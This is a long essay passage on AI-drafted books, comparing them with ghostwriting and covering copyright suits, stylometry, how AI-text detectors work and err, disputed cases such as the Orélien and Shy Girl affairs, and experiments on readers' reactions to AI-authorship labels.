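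For factual books, it matters most that someone involved knows the facts. J. R. Moehringer could ask Prince Harry what had happened, and Harry could correct him. A surgeon can likewise correct a memoir worded by AI by checking every line. But a seller can have AI write a gardening guide and publish it under an invented expert's name, without anyone involved having gardened. Syndicates could also have published guides by invented experts, but a hired writer would have had to look things up, and might have refused. Rogelberg cites a report by Originality.AI, a company that sells AI detection, which flagged 63 per cent of more than 2,000 recent books on religion as probably machine-written. The company benefits from a high figure, but even a much lower one would be a problem for readers who want to know whose beliefs they are reading.

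Like AI models, human ghostwriters learn from other writers' books. Andrew Neiderman learned to imitate V. C. Andrews by reading her books, but her estate had agreed to it and earned royalties. Authors have sued OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, alleging that the companies used their books to train models without permission. Many of these authors now compete with novels drafted by those models.

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for traces of older books in the bestselling novels in their sample by searching for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. One example was "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such phrases made up 41.6 per cent of the words in the 200 top-earning novels with substantial AI text and 37.2 per cent in the top 200 without any AI text. They made up 19.1 per cent in 200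 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes.

The gap between the AI novels and the other self-published bestsellers is therefore small compared with the gap between either group and the prize novels. Popular fiction has always reused other people's phrases, and a shared phrase does not show that a model copied it from a particular book. Among the AI novels, the overlap also rose by 7.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in revenue. The researchers found no clear rise among the other self-published bestsellers, but the difference between the two trends was only marginally significant.

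The study may matter more in court. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training on copyrighted books, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that AI companies might lose such cases if their models flooded the market with competing works, but the authors suing Meta had not produced evidence of this. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, offer their results as such evidence. If they are right, other novelists have the strongest complaint about Hart's novels. Telling readers that a model wrote the books might reduce Hart's sales, but it would not pay those novelists for the use of their work.

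## Proving who or what wrote a text

Coral Hart says that models draft her novels, so nobody has to prove it. In most disputes over AI authorship, though, the credited author denies using a model, and publishers, agents and prize juries have to decide whether to believe them. People who suspected a ghostwriter had a similar problem, but a hired writer usually left more evidence than a model does.

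### How hidden human writers come to light

A ghostwriter normally has a contract, a payment and a memory of doing the work. Mildred Benson had all three, and her signed releases backed up her 1980 testimony. Ghostwriters' names also often leak, as J. R. Moehringer's did before *Spare* came out.

Payment records can point to a writer even when nobody reveals the name. In 2016 the Italian journalist Claudio Gatti used them to try to identify Elena Ferrante, the pseudonymous author of a series of novels set in Naples. He found that payments from Ferrante's publisher to the translator Anita Raja had risen steeply as the novels became international bestsellers.

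Stylometry, the statistical comparison of writing habits, pointed to someone else. In *What is Elena Ferrante?* (2018), Arjuna Tuzzi and Michele Cortelazzo compared 150 Italian novels by 40 authors and found that Ferrante's were closest to those of Domenico Starnone, Raja's husband. Starnone has denied being Ferrante, and Ferrante has never confirmed any name. The payments and the similarity in style may not show who wrote the books, because the couple could have worked together.

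Stylometry relies mostly on words that writers use without thinking. In the classic case, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied the *Federalist Papers*, essays written in the 1780s in support of the US Constitution. Supporters of Alexander Hamilton and supporters of James Madison had claimed the same twelve essays. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison hardly ever did. Mosteller and Wallace combined many such small differences and concluded in 1964 that Madison had very probably written all twelve.

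### Robert Galbraith

*The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel, came out in April 2013. Its credited author was Robert Galbraith, supposedly a former military policeman. It got good reviews but sold only about 1,500 hardbacks in Britain in three months. (J. K. Rowling later put total sales at 8,500, counting ebooks, audiobooks and library copies.)

In July a *Sunday Times* columnist praised the book on Twitter, and an anonymous user replied that Rowling had written it. The newspaper's arts editor, Richard Brooks, found that Galbraith and Rowling shared an agent, a publisher and an editor. This suggested they were the same person, but agents and editors work with many writers, so the newspaper sent the text to two academics, Patrick Juola in Pittsburgh and Peter Millican in Oxford.

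Juola explained his method in a post on Language Log. He compared the novel with Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and with one book each by the crime writers Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid. He ran four tests:

1. the share of words of each length
2. how often the text used each of the 100 most common words
3. how often it used each sequence of four characters
4. how often it used each pair of neighbouring words

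Rowling was the only writer who came first or second in every test. This is impressive because the novel of hers used for comparison, *The Casual Vacancy*, is about a parish council. A program that picked up only the subject matter would have chosen one of the crime writers.

The program could only choose among four people, so it would have picked the closest match even if someone else had written the book. Juola did not regard the result as proof. The newspaper put its evidence to Rowling's representatives, and she admitted that she was Galbraith. The anonymous Twitter user turned out to be a friend of the wife of a partner at Rowling's law firm. The firm apologised, and the solicitors' regulator fined the partner £1,000.

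The BookScan sales service recorded 43 hardback sales in Britain in the week before the news and 17,662 in the week after, about 411 times as many. Because the text hadn't changed, this is about as clean a measure as anyone will get of what a famous name adds to a book's sales, although, as with *Naked Came the Stranger*, it doesn't show what the earlier buyers thought.

Most of the evidence that Robert Galbraith was J.K. Rowling depended on people: a solicitor who gossiped, an agent and editor who also worked with Rowling, and Rowling herself, who confirmed it. When a model drafts a book, the writer may be the only person who knows. Investigators then have only the text, any files the writer kept, and what the writer tells them.

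### What an AI detector measures

Stylometry identifies which of several known writers' work a text most resembles. An AI detector estimates whether a text resembles machine writing in general, without needing a list of candidate authors.

Many early detectors measured how predictable each word was, because language models tend to choose likely words. The US Constitution looked machine-written because models had seen it so often in training that every word was predictable. People writing in a second language also tend to choose common words. When Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors in 2023, the detectors flagged an average of 61 per cent of English exam essays by non-native speakers as machine-written.

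Pangram, the detector at the centre of most of the 2026 disputes, works differently. Its founders, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, described in 2024 how they trained it on pairs of texts. For each human text, they had a model write another on the same subject and of similar length, so the software had to learn differences in style rather than topic. They then ran the detector on a large collection of human writing, made machine versions of the texts it wrongly flagged, and trained it again.

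Every detector examines only wording, so it can't show whether the author, an editor or a friend used the model. It also can't detect the use of a model for research, plotting or brainstorming if no machine-written sentences remain in the book, although a contract may forbid some of these uses.

Pangram's score is easy to misread. The software judges a text passage by passage, so "100%" for a novel can mean that it labelled every passage as AI. That score estimates how much of the book is machine-written, not the probability that the book contains any AI text, which could be 100 per cent even if a chatbot had written only one paragraph. Neither figure is the false-positive rate, which is how often the software flags text that a human wrote.

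### How often detectors are wrong

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by the University of Chicago economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, is the most useful independent test. They took nearly 2,000 passages by humans, including news stories, reviews, CVs and extracts from novels, and had several leading models write equivalents. They then ran everything through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free one based on a model called RoBERTa.

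The commercial detectors did much better than the free one, and Pangram did best. Its rates of false positives and false negatives were close to zero, even on very short passages and on text altered by a "humanizer", software meant to disguise AI writing. When Jabarian and Imas allowed at most one false positive in 200 human texts, only Pangram could meet that limit without missing a lot of AI text.

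This is strong evidence that a good detector is far better than guesswork. But the tests used passages written by either a human or a model, whereas both may have revised a disputed novel many times. The passages were also in English, and models have changed a lot since 2025.

People can be good at this too, if they have enough practice. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) gave 300 articles to five such users. The majority vote of the five was wrong about only one article, a better result than most of the software achieved. Experienced readers' suspicions are therefore reasonable to take seriously, though anonymous critics online usually haven't passed such a test.

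### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate detector can produce a worrying number of false accusations, depending on how many of the texts contain AI writing. Suppose publishers check 10,000 manuscripts with a detector that flags 99 per cent of those containing AI text and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest, the false-positive limit that Pangram met in the Chicago test.

If 20 per cent of the manuscripts contain AI text:

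AI manuscripts flagged: 2,000 × 0.99 = 1,980

Human manuscripts flagged: 8,000 × 0.005 = 40

Human share of all flagged manuscripts: 40 ÷ 2,020 ≈ 2%

If only 1 per cent contain AI text:

AI manuscripts flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

Human manuscripts flagged: 9,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50

Human share of all flagged manuscripts: 50 ÷ 149 ≈ 33%

The same software is therefore wrong about one in fifty flagged authors in one pile and one in three in the other. Pangram estimates that its false-positive rate is far lower, at 1 in 10,000 (de Vignemont, 2026, *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box*). At that rate, each pile would contain about one falsely flagged human author. This is the company's figure for its own product, and de Vignemont adds that it can vary with the language of the text, among other things.

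Nobody knows which pile is closer to what agents and publishers receive. The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study that found AI text in about half of the books published in 2025 and sold on Amazon. That figure includes many self-published books, and a literary agency that asks writers about AI before taking them on should see less AI text. Such screening makes a false accusation less likely overall, but a larger share of the agency's flagged authors will be innocent.

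The sums also assume one verdict for each manuscript. A 90,000-word novel divided into 300-word passages has 300 chances to trigger a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent per passage, a human-written novel would have one or two flagged passages on average, so a few flags are very weak evidence of AI authorship. A novel with nearly every passage flagged is much harder to explain by chance, though an unusual style could cause the same error throughout.

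### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette's British arm republished it that autumn, and its American imprint Orbit planned to do the same in spring 2026.

The accusations began with the novel's style. Wall reports in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* that in mid-2025 a Reddit user who claimed to be a book editor complained that nearly every noun had an adjective, similes described most of the actions, and descriptions came in threes. Plenty of human novelists write like this, so the style was at most grounds for suspicion.

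In March 2026 the *New York Times* took what it considered evidence of AI use in *Shy Girl* to Hachette. Publishers Weekly reports that Hachette removed the book from its website shortly afterwards. Hachette maintains that Orbit decided to cancel the book before the newspaper's article appeared, according to *Hachette Cancels 'Shy Girl' For Being AI Generated* (Somers, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since the newspaper contacted Hachette before publishing the article.

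Somers's headline overstates the evidence. Hachette spoke of a long and thorough review, but Wall notes that it didn't say definitively whether AI had written the book. Hachette also had a commercial reason to cancel the book without settling that question, because it might not have been able to stop others from copying the text if a model had written much of it.

Ballard says the writing was hers and that a friend who edited the book used AI without telling her. Clients who blamed their ghostwriters offered the same sort of defence, and hers may be true. She and her accusers may therefore agree that some AI text got into the book but disagree about who put it there, which a detector can't determine. Ballard told the *New York Times* she was taking legal action. If a case goes ahead, lawyers may be able to demand the friend's files, as lawsuits exposed the Nancy Drew releases and Wyeth's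 memos.

### A crime novel with fourteen bidders

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian-born graduate student in Texas, lost a far more valuable contract. Fourteen publishers bid for the American rights to his first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and a Macmillan imprint won with an offer of more than $2 million. The deal collapsed in July 2026, after his agents told the publisher they could no longer support the book because of concerns about AI.

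Falade denies using AI for anything but research and believes that race was behind the cancellation, The Week reports. His account would make the book AI-assisted at most, and Amazon's rules would not have required him to report that. The agents' decision shows that they had lost confidence in the book, not that a model wrote it. They had a strong financial interest in the sale, so they presumably did not drop it lightly. They also had other clients to sell to the same publishers.

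### *C'était ça ou mourir*

Thélyson Orélien's novel about a teacher who flees Haiti and crosses twelve countries to reach Canada was the sensation of the French autumn season. On 21 September 2026 an anonymous X account with 92 followers posted screenshots from Pangram and accused him of writing the book almost entirely with AI. Four days later the Goncourt academy removed it from its first selection of sixteen novels (Murua, *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*, 2026). The academy judged that the novel was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI (Yaktu, *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection*, 2026).

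Accounts of the tests disagree. De Vignemont reports that newsrooms ran the novel through other detectors and got conflicting results. RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026) reports that the academy's president, Philippe Claudel, insisted that everything pointed the same way whichever detector people used. De Vignemont and Claudel may be describing different tests. Pangram's Max Spero had no doubt that the novel contained AI text but conceded that his result was statistical and left some uncertainty. Léa Bory, a specialist in text analysis, said she had suspected AI before using any detector because of the repeated phrasing, the rhythm of threes and the very even style.

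The accusers also had their own interests. Samuel Fitoussi, a columnist for the conservative newspaper *Le Figaro*, at first denied running the account, then admitted he was one of the group behind it. De Vignemont argues that they stood to gain politically by discrediting a Black immigrant's novel about migration. Fitoussi denies a political motive. His motives don't make the Pangram result less accurate, but they may have affected which books the group tested. The academy later ran the other fifteen novels through Pangram. Claudel said they passed easily, apart from a few trivial traces, but did not name the novels that had them.

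On 13 October Orélien denied that a machine had created a single sentence of the novel. He admitted that he had plagiarised other writers years before, which damaged his credibility but is not evidence about this novel. He said he had begun it in 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, well before ChatGPT existed.

His Canadian publisher, Boréal, supported him at first. In a statement quoted in *Utilisation de l'IA* (Fragasso-Marquis, 2026), it said that publishers should not have to demand proof from their authors. But it also admitted that it had only his word for the manuscript's history before 12 September 2025, when Boréal received the text.

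A week later Boréal dropped him. It had collected all the working versions of the novel and paid an outside analyst to examine them. The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026) reports that the analyst found "traces of AI tags in the metadata" of some documents (metadata is information a file stores about itself, such as its creation date and the program that made it). Boréal concluded that AI had played a part in the writing, but said it did not know how large a part and would probably never find out. La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026) reports that, according to Boréal, he had repeatedly assured the publisher that he had not used AI at all.

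The same day, Orélien told the newspaper *Libération* that he had used AI for research, according to *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches après sa rupture* (Bossa, 2026). This admission does not strictly contradict his earlier denial, which was about sentences, but does contradict what Boréal says he told it.

Several different claims are mixed up in this dispute, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

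| Claim | Main evidence | Orélien's answer |
|---|---|---|
| He used AI somewhere in the work | Metadata in some drafts; his own admission | Yes, for research |
| AI worded some of the published text | Detectors; Bory's reading of the style | No |
| AI wrote nearly all of it | Pangram's score of almost 100% | No, he had a full draft in 2019 |

Only the first claim is now beyond reasonable dispute. An AI tag in a draft might come from a pasted chapter or from a pasted list of dates. The high Pangram score makes the other two claims considerably more likely, because it would be surprising if the software were wrong about a whole novel by a writer who also turned out to have hidden some AI use. Still, Boréal, which had more documents than anyone else, did not go as far as the Goncourt academy.

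### *Wild Horse Country*

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent, Sara O'Keefe, in a single day. Her first novel, a love story set at a Nevada mustang sanctuary, had already sold in several countries. Kathleen Schmidt, who posts about publishing on Substack, shared a report by the journalist Jeff Sneider that reprints O'Keefe's letter explaining her decision.

O'Keefe had asked Mertens at the start whether she used AI, and Mertens said no. The agency's contract banned AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe had also run parts of the novel through detectors from Grammarly and Winston AI, and both had labelled them human. Then a British publisher contacted her at nine one morning with a "very concerning result" from Pangram. By the time she wrote her letter later that day, she had dropped Mertens, suspended the deals still under negotiation and promised to unwind the rest.

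Mertens admits using Grammarly to correct punctuation, grammar and formatting but denies using a language model for her prose. She gave O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of plans and character notes. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she also has research and handwritten notes to support her denial.

Two detectors labelled the text human and one flagged it as AI, but that count doesn't settle whether Mertens used AI. A detector that misses a lot of AI text will often label it human, so a clean result from it is weak evidence. But O'Keefe's letter gives no score and no share of flagged passages, so an outsider can't tell whether Pangram flagged the whole book or a few pages. She wrote that the result contradicted Mertens's story and left a question mark over the novel. She described the doubt honestly, and nobody has published a finding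 that Mertens used a model to write the book.

### Drafts and logs

Mertens's drafts are better evidence than a denial. A person writing a novel usually leaves behind abandoned scenes, renamed characters and chapters that get worse before they get better. Online word processors automatically keep dated versions, and Grammarly's Authorship tool records which words a writer typed and which she pasted. Faking months of such drafts and records would take some trouble.

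Faking evidence of authorship is getting easier, however. A model that can write a novel can also write ten rougher drafts of it and a set of character notes, which a writer can copy out by hand. She can also retype a chatbot's paragraphs from her phone, and the log will show a person typing. A supervised test proves less for a novelist than it did for Richard Belt, who could carve a bust in front of the court in 1882. Writing a good page under supervision is useful evidence that she can write one, but she may still have had help with the rest of the book.

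Records are most convincing if they predate the technology or if someone else has held them since before the dispute. A dated copy of Orélien's 2019 draft, perhaps in an old email to a friend, would be very hard to dispute. Investigators could compare it with the published book, and any passage that matched could not have come from ChatGPT. It would not show who wrote the passages added later. Boréal says it tried and failed to gather evidence that would clear him, and that he then refused to provide anything more. This looks bad for him, but some writers lose old computers or throw their drafts away.

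Positive evidence of AI use is easier to interpret. If a writer's chatbot account contained chapters of her novel dated before the manuscript, that would be nearly conclusive. Publishers have no right to search their authors' accounts, though. A writer could also delete the conversations or use a model that runs on her own computer, so an empty account doesn't prove that she wrote without AI.

### Rules that depend on catching people

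Agents and publishers can write rules about AI, but they can't expect to enforce all of them equally. O'Keefe's contract allowed AI for background research and banned it for everything else. A detector may reveal machine-written sentences, but it can't show that a chatbot suggested the plot. A writer who breaks the ban by getting help with her plot will probably never be caught unless she admits it. Another writer may have to defend a book she wrote herself because her natural style resembles a model's. Publishing researcher Rachel Noorda asks in Publishers Weekly how such authors are supposed to prove that their writing is human.

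The proof required should depend on the penalty. A prize jury has no duty to shortlist anybody, so it can reasonably pass over a novel that it thinks a machine probably wrote. Announcing that suspicion to the press or cancelling a $2 million contract does much more damage. A detector result seems a good reason to ask the author for drafts and allow time for a reply, but a poor reason to end a career immediately.

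Testing everyone would be fairer than testing only the writers somebody dislikes, but it would produce more false alarms in total. It would also lead dishonest writers to reword AI-written sentences until the detector passed them. Honest writers would have to keep records for years in case anyone accused them.

A rule can avoid some of this difficulty by requiring a specific statement from the author, for instance that no model worded any of the published text. This at least makes clear what would count as a lie, which was unclear when Boréal and Orélien talked about whether he had "used" AI. Human-authored marks also rely on such promises. But O'Keefe had asked her client a direct question, put a ban in the contract, run two detectors and looked at eleven drafts, and she still could not tell who had written the book.

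## How readers react to an AI label

Vanderbilt University's 2023 condolence message about a shooting in Michigan cited ChatGPT much as academics cite conversations with colleagues: "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023". According to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023), two deans and a graduate student signed the email. One of the deans apologised the next day for "poor judgment", and both deans stepped back from their work in the diversity office while the university investigated.

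Students would probably never have known that the office used ChatGPT if it had left out the line saying so. But The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* notes that the email also didn't point students to any Vanderbilt organisation that could support them. The email was bland too, and a human committee could easily have written something just as bland. So it is hard to tell how much of the anger was about the use of AI, but experiments can separate reactions to AI use from reactions to the text itself.

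### The same story under two labels

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports sixteen experiments on AI labels, run with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. In a typical experiment, Americans recruited online read a poem or a short piece of prose by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had written it and others that a person had, usually "a participant in a prior study". On average the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A drop of that size would take a story from 5.0 out of 7 to about 4.7.

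Most of the sixteen experiments tested what makes this disclosure penalty larger or smaller. Raj and colleagues tried first-person and third-person texts, happy and sad ones, and stories about people, animals, aliens and robots. They also had some participants first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities, and gave the model a name, a gender and a picture. Some apparent effects did not replicate. Alien characters reduced the penalty in one experiment but not in the next, and humanising the model increased it in one experiment but not in the next two. This is a good reason to be wary of the other evidence on AI labels, most of which comes from single experiments.

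One of the later experiments used five winning stories from a writing competition, published from 2018 to 2022, which people presumably wrote without AI. Participants rated the stories 0.393 points lower if they believed that a model had written them, and 0.390 points lower if they believed that a person had written them using a model. The participants must therefore have been reacting to the label rather than to AI prose.

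A more precise label may do less harm to writers who use AI only lightly. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, collected essays and stories that people had written alone, with ChatGPT polishing their drafts, or with ChatGPT writing the first draft. Another 786 people rated the pieces, about half of them knowing how each writer had used ChatGPT. This knowledge lowered ratings most when ChatGPT had written the first draft, and made no significant difference when people had written alone. Amazon's distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted text therefore seems to reflect a difference readers care about, though they would need to see it on the label.

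Raj and colleagues think the penalty is mainly about authenticity. Participants who believed that AI was involved found the writing less authentic, and the penalty disappeared once the researchers controlled for perceived authenticity. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the penalty, because participants rated the writing and its authenticity in the same survey. Someone who has come to dislike a story may call it inauthentic because they can't name a better reason.

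An AI label can lower readers' ratings even when they like the writing. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,682 people to read six short stories each, with labels that were sometimes false. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6 per cent higher than the human ones for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement. Ratings of the AI stories rose by another 3 per cent when readers believed that a person had written them, so AI stories falsely labelled as human got the best ratings in this experiment.

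### Personal messages and encyclopaedia entries

The participants in these experiments had no relationship with the writer, whereas Vanderbilt's students were hearing from their own university. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, tested how much readers' reactions to disclosure depend on the kind of writing. They gave each of 261 people in Japan four texts from a set of 18 covering six purposes: persuading, interacting with others, reflecting, describing, exploring an idea and imagining. Participants first rated the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and how much they would like to deal with the author again. The researchers then highlighted sentences, told participants that AI had generated or edited them, and asked for new ratings. The share of the text attributed to AI ranged from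 none to all.

The author's ratings generally fell on all five measures, and they fell further as the supposed share of AI text rose. They fell most for personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital. Writers of these messages lost about a third of a point more for trustworthiness and half a point more for likability, on a seven-point scale, than writers of factual descriptions such as encyclopaedia entries. Novelists and poets did not lose significantly more than encyclopaedia writers on either measure.

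Participants also explained their ratings in 929 comments, 132 of which were complaints that the writing was mechanical or awkward. But GPT-4o had written all of the texts, and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random, so those sentences were no more mechanical than the rest. People seem to find such faults once they expect them. Another 103 comments were about a lack of effort, and one participant doubted the sincerity of an apology letter that was supposedly 10 per cent AI. However, the most common comment, made 183 times, was that the author had used AI appropriately. Most of these comments were about texts where the supposed AI share was under half.

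Nakano and colleagues say that using AI made writers of persuasive and personal pieces seem more competent, but their figures suggest only that these writers lost less perceived competence than writers of factual descriptions did. The drops may also be larger than a label on a book cover would cause, because asking people to rate the same writer before and after revealing the AI use encourages them to change their answers.

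### Who thinks disclosure is necessary

Readers are more likely than writers to think that a writer needs to disclose AI use. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 Americans to imagine either reading or writing a text made with AI's help, and to say whether disclosure was necessary. The odds of saying yes were 79.7 per cent lower for writers than for readers. If 80 per cent of readers said yes, for example, about 45 per cent of writers would.

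That figure applies only to cases where the writer gave the model little guidance. When the writer had a definite plan and steered the model towards it, the gap almost vanished, because readers thought disclosure less necessary and writers thought it slightly more necessary.

The writer's effort had no detectable effect on whether participants wanted disclosure. It also mattered little whether the text was meant to entertain, to teach or to help someone judge the writer, as in a job application. Participants cared more about whether the writer could have produced something similar alone and how much of the model's wording the text used. Using that wording directly multiplied the odds of wanting disclosure by about 2.6.

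The result on effort doesn't necessarily contradict the complaints about laziness in the Japanese study, because the two groups were answering different questions. A reader may think better of an author who worked hard and still want to be told that a model wrote the sentences. Such a reader would presumably give Coral Hart credit for her chapter outlines but think less of her for using the model's wording.

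### A ghostwriter or a machine

Most of these experiments compared AI with a person working alone. Far fewer compared AI help with human help, which is the comparison needed to learn whether readers regard a model as worse than a ghostwriter.

Liu, Kang and Wei (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*, asked 208 people to imagine that a close friend was offering them support, giving them advice or celebrating their birthday. The friend did this alone, with AI's help or with another person's help. Participants thought a friend who used AI had made less effort than one who acted alone, and they were less satisfied with the friendship and less certain about it. But their answers did not differ significantly between a friend who used AI and one who got help from another person. If that result is right, Vanderbilt might not have done much better by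 telling students that it had paid a freelancer to write its condolences. However, the study is early and fairly small, with about 23 people for each of its nine versions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

In a later experiment closer to the book trade, *Can ChatGPT be an author?*, Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025) asked 602 people about someone who had a low, medium or high degree of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI. The amount of help affected how far participants regarded the novelist as the book's author and creator, and as responsible for it, but the type of helper did not. Participants also thought it more important to disclose human help than AI help.

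This result supports the comparison with ghostwriting and counts against the view that hiding a model is obviously worse than hiding a person. One likely reason for it is fairness to the helper. Participants gave human assistants more credit than AI for the same amount of work, so they may have felt that a person deserved to be named, as critics of *Nineteen Steps* did.

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people made holiday postcards in several ways, some with GPT-3, and posted them online. Participants tended to feel that text produced by GPT-3 belonged to the AI, but only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the space for the author's name.

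In a second experiment, 96 people each received two finished postcards, supposedly one from an AI and one from a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written both. This time they chose the author's name from a menu. Seventy-nine credited the ghostwriter and 71 credited the AI. One participant said a person should be credited because "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?" Another compared AI to Word, which nobody credits.

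The difference between 79 and 71 could be due to chance. Draxler and colleagues report it as highly significant, with a test value of 31.92, but the test they name cannot give a value above 8 when the totals differ by only eight people. The gap was even smaller for opinions about rules, with 63 of the 96 participants saying that marking human help should be mandatory and 59 saying the same for AI help. The menu may have made a bigger difference, since about three quarters of people credited the AI when it was on a list, but under a quarter did so when given a blank space. Medical researchers were likewise more willing to tick a box about AI than to mention it in their papers.

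None of these participants read a novel, and credit for a postcard matters much less than credit for a book. A better test would give three groups the same chapter under a celebrity's name, with one group believing that she wrote it alone, another that she had a ghostwriter and the third that she used a model. Until someone runs this test, it remains quite possible that part of the AI penalty is a penalty for having any help at all. Ghostwriters' clients have mostly avoided that penalty by not mentioning their help.

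### Lower ratings, similar spending

A reader who gives a labelled story a lower rating may still want to know how it ends. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 Americans and a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of the participants believed that Brown had written it, and the other half knew that ChatGPT had. The researchers stopped the story partway through and asked each person how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the rest, and how many minutes of typing, up to six, they would do for it. Some participants then had to pay or type, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

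The group that knew about ChatGPT rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower and found it more predictable and less authentic. But their average offer of money differed from the others' by only 0.2 cents, on an average of about 18. They also offered to do almost as much typing, and spent only about 2 per cent less time reading. Even the 36.6 per cent of participants who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so, although they gave the labelled story much lower ratings.

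This fits what happened with *Girl Online*, where the complaints were loud and the sales were excellent. It doesn't show that labels have no effect on spending, because the effect one would expect is too small for this experiment to detect. Abel and Johnson found that people who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more. If the label affected spending to the same extent, the expected drop would be:

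0.28 × 4.8 cents ≈ 1.3 cents, or about 7 per cent

The experiment could rule out a large drop in spending, but probably not one of 1.3 cents.

The choice of story, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, may also have helped the AI label. People who knew that ChatGPT had written it were more likely to expect the professor to start using AI himself, and some may have been curious to see how an AI would write about the subject. A labelled romance that had nothing to do with AI would not have that attraction.

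In one experiment, Raj and colleagues also asked participants to give up ten cents to read another piece. The label made no significant difference to their willingness to pay, but it did not reliably lower ratings there either.

Shoppers can act on a mild dislike of AI writing more easily than participants in these experiments could. Participants could either pay for one particular text or go without, and Abel and Johnson's participants had already read part of it. Someone browsing for a thriller sees the label before starting to read, with dozens of similar thrillers on the same screen. If two look equally good, even a slight preference for human writing could decide the sale, so a 6 per cent drop in ratings might reduce sales by far more than 6 per cent. But shoppers might not notice the label, and only a trial in a real shop could show how it affects sales.

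### Whether the penalty will fade

Raj and colleagues found no sign that the penalty faded over the fifteen months of their experiments, and participants who knew AI tools well were not consistently more forgiving. But the experiments ended in June 2024, and the models and people's experience of them have changed a great deal since. The researchers leave open whether the penalty will last, shrink or reverse.

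Some evidence suggests that familiarity with AI softens readers' reactions. Nakano and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy marked authors down less, and Fang and colleagues found that such people were less likely to call disclosure necessary. However, people who like AI are more likely to learn about it, so these results don't show that hostile readers would become less hostile as they learned more. Abel and Johnson found that familiarity with AI made no significant difference.

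Sears and Weisberg found a 3 per cent effect in 2026, about half the earlier average of 6.2 per cent. The two teams used different stories and questions, so the difference is not good evidence of a trend. Repeating one of the 2023 experiments with the same texts and new participants would be a better test of whether the effect is shrinking.

I suspect part of the penalty will fade. Some readers mark down a labelled story because they expect clumsy prose, and they should learn that models can write well. But a better model won't satisfy readers who want to feel that another person is speaking to them.

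### Why few writers will volunteer a label

For now, people who disclose AI use can expect readers to trust their writing less. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a work email or social media post in favour of remote working, from someone called JT. Participants then learned that JT had written it alone, had used AI to refine it, or had AI write all of it. Participants found the versions involving AI less trustworthy and less authentic, and were less willing to rely on them. They also believed it was important to disclose AI use.

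It is consistent to want information and then act on it, although Sahebi and colleagues call this combination a paradox. Shoppers who want ingredients listed on a packet sometimes read them and decide not to buy it. The difficulty is that writers choose whether to give readers the information, and are worse off if they do.

Suppose a novelist has used a model to draft a thriller, which will earn her $3,000 if readers assume she wrote it herself. Suppose also that an AI label would cut her sales by 6.2 per cent, the same as the average drop in ratings, and that exposure would cost her the whole $3,000. Her expected earnings are then:

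| Her choice | No chance of exposure | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the book | $2,814 | $2,814 | $2,814 |
| Say nothing | $3,000 | $2,970 | $2,700 |

She does better by saying nothing unless the chance of exposure is above 6.2 per cent. For one self-published thriller among thousands, the chance is probably well below that. It is higher for a first novel that publishers are fighting over, because journalists and rival bidders may run it through a detector. But disclosure would also hurt that novelist more, since an agency like Sara O'Keefe's would not accept the book.

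In theory, if every novelist who worked without AI said so, a novelist who had used it would gain nothing by keeping quiet, because readers could assume that the rest had used it. This would work only if readers were suspicious of unlabelled books and trusted the novelists who deny using AI. Readers also can't reliably tell from the text itself. In Sears and Weisberg's second experiment, with about 900 people, participants correctly identified who had written a text 39 per cent of the time in one test and 52 per cent in the other, according to Il Foglio.

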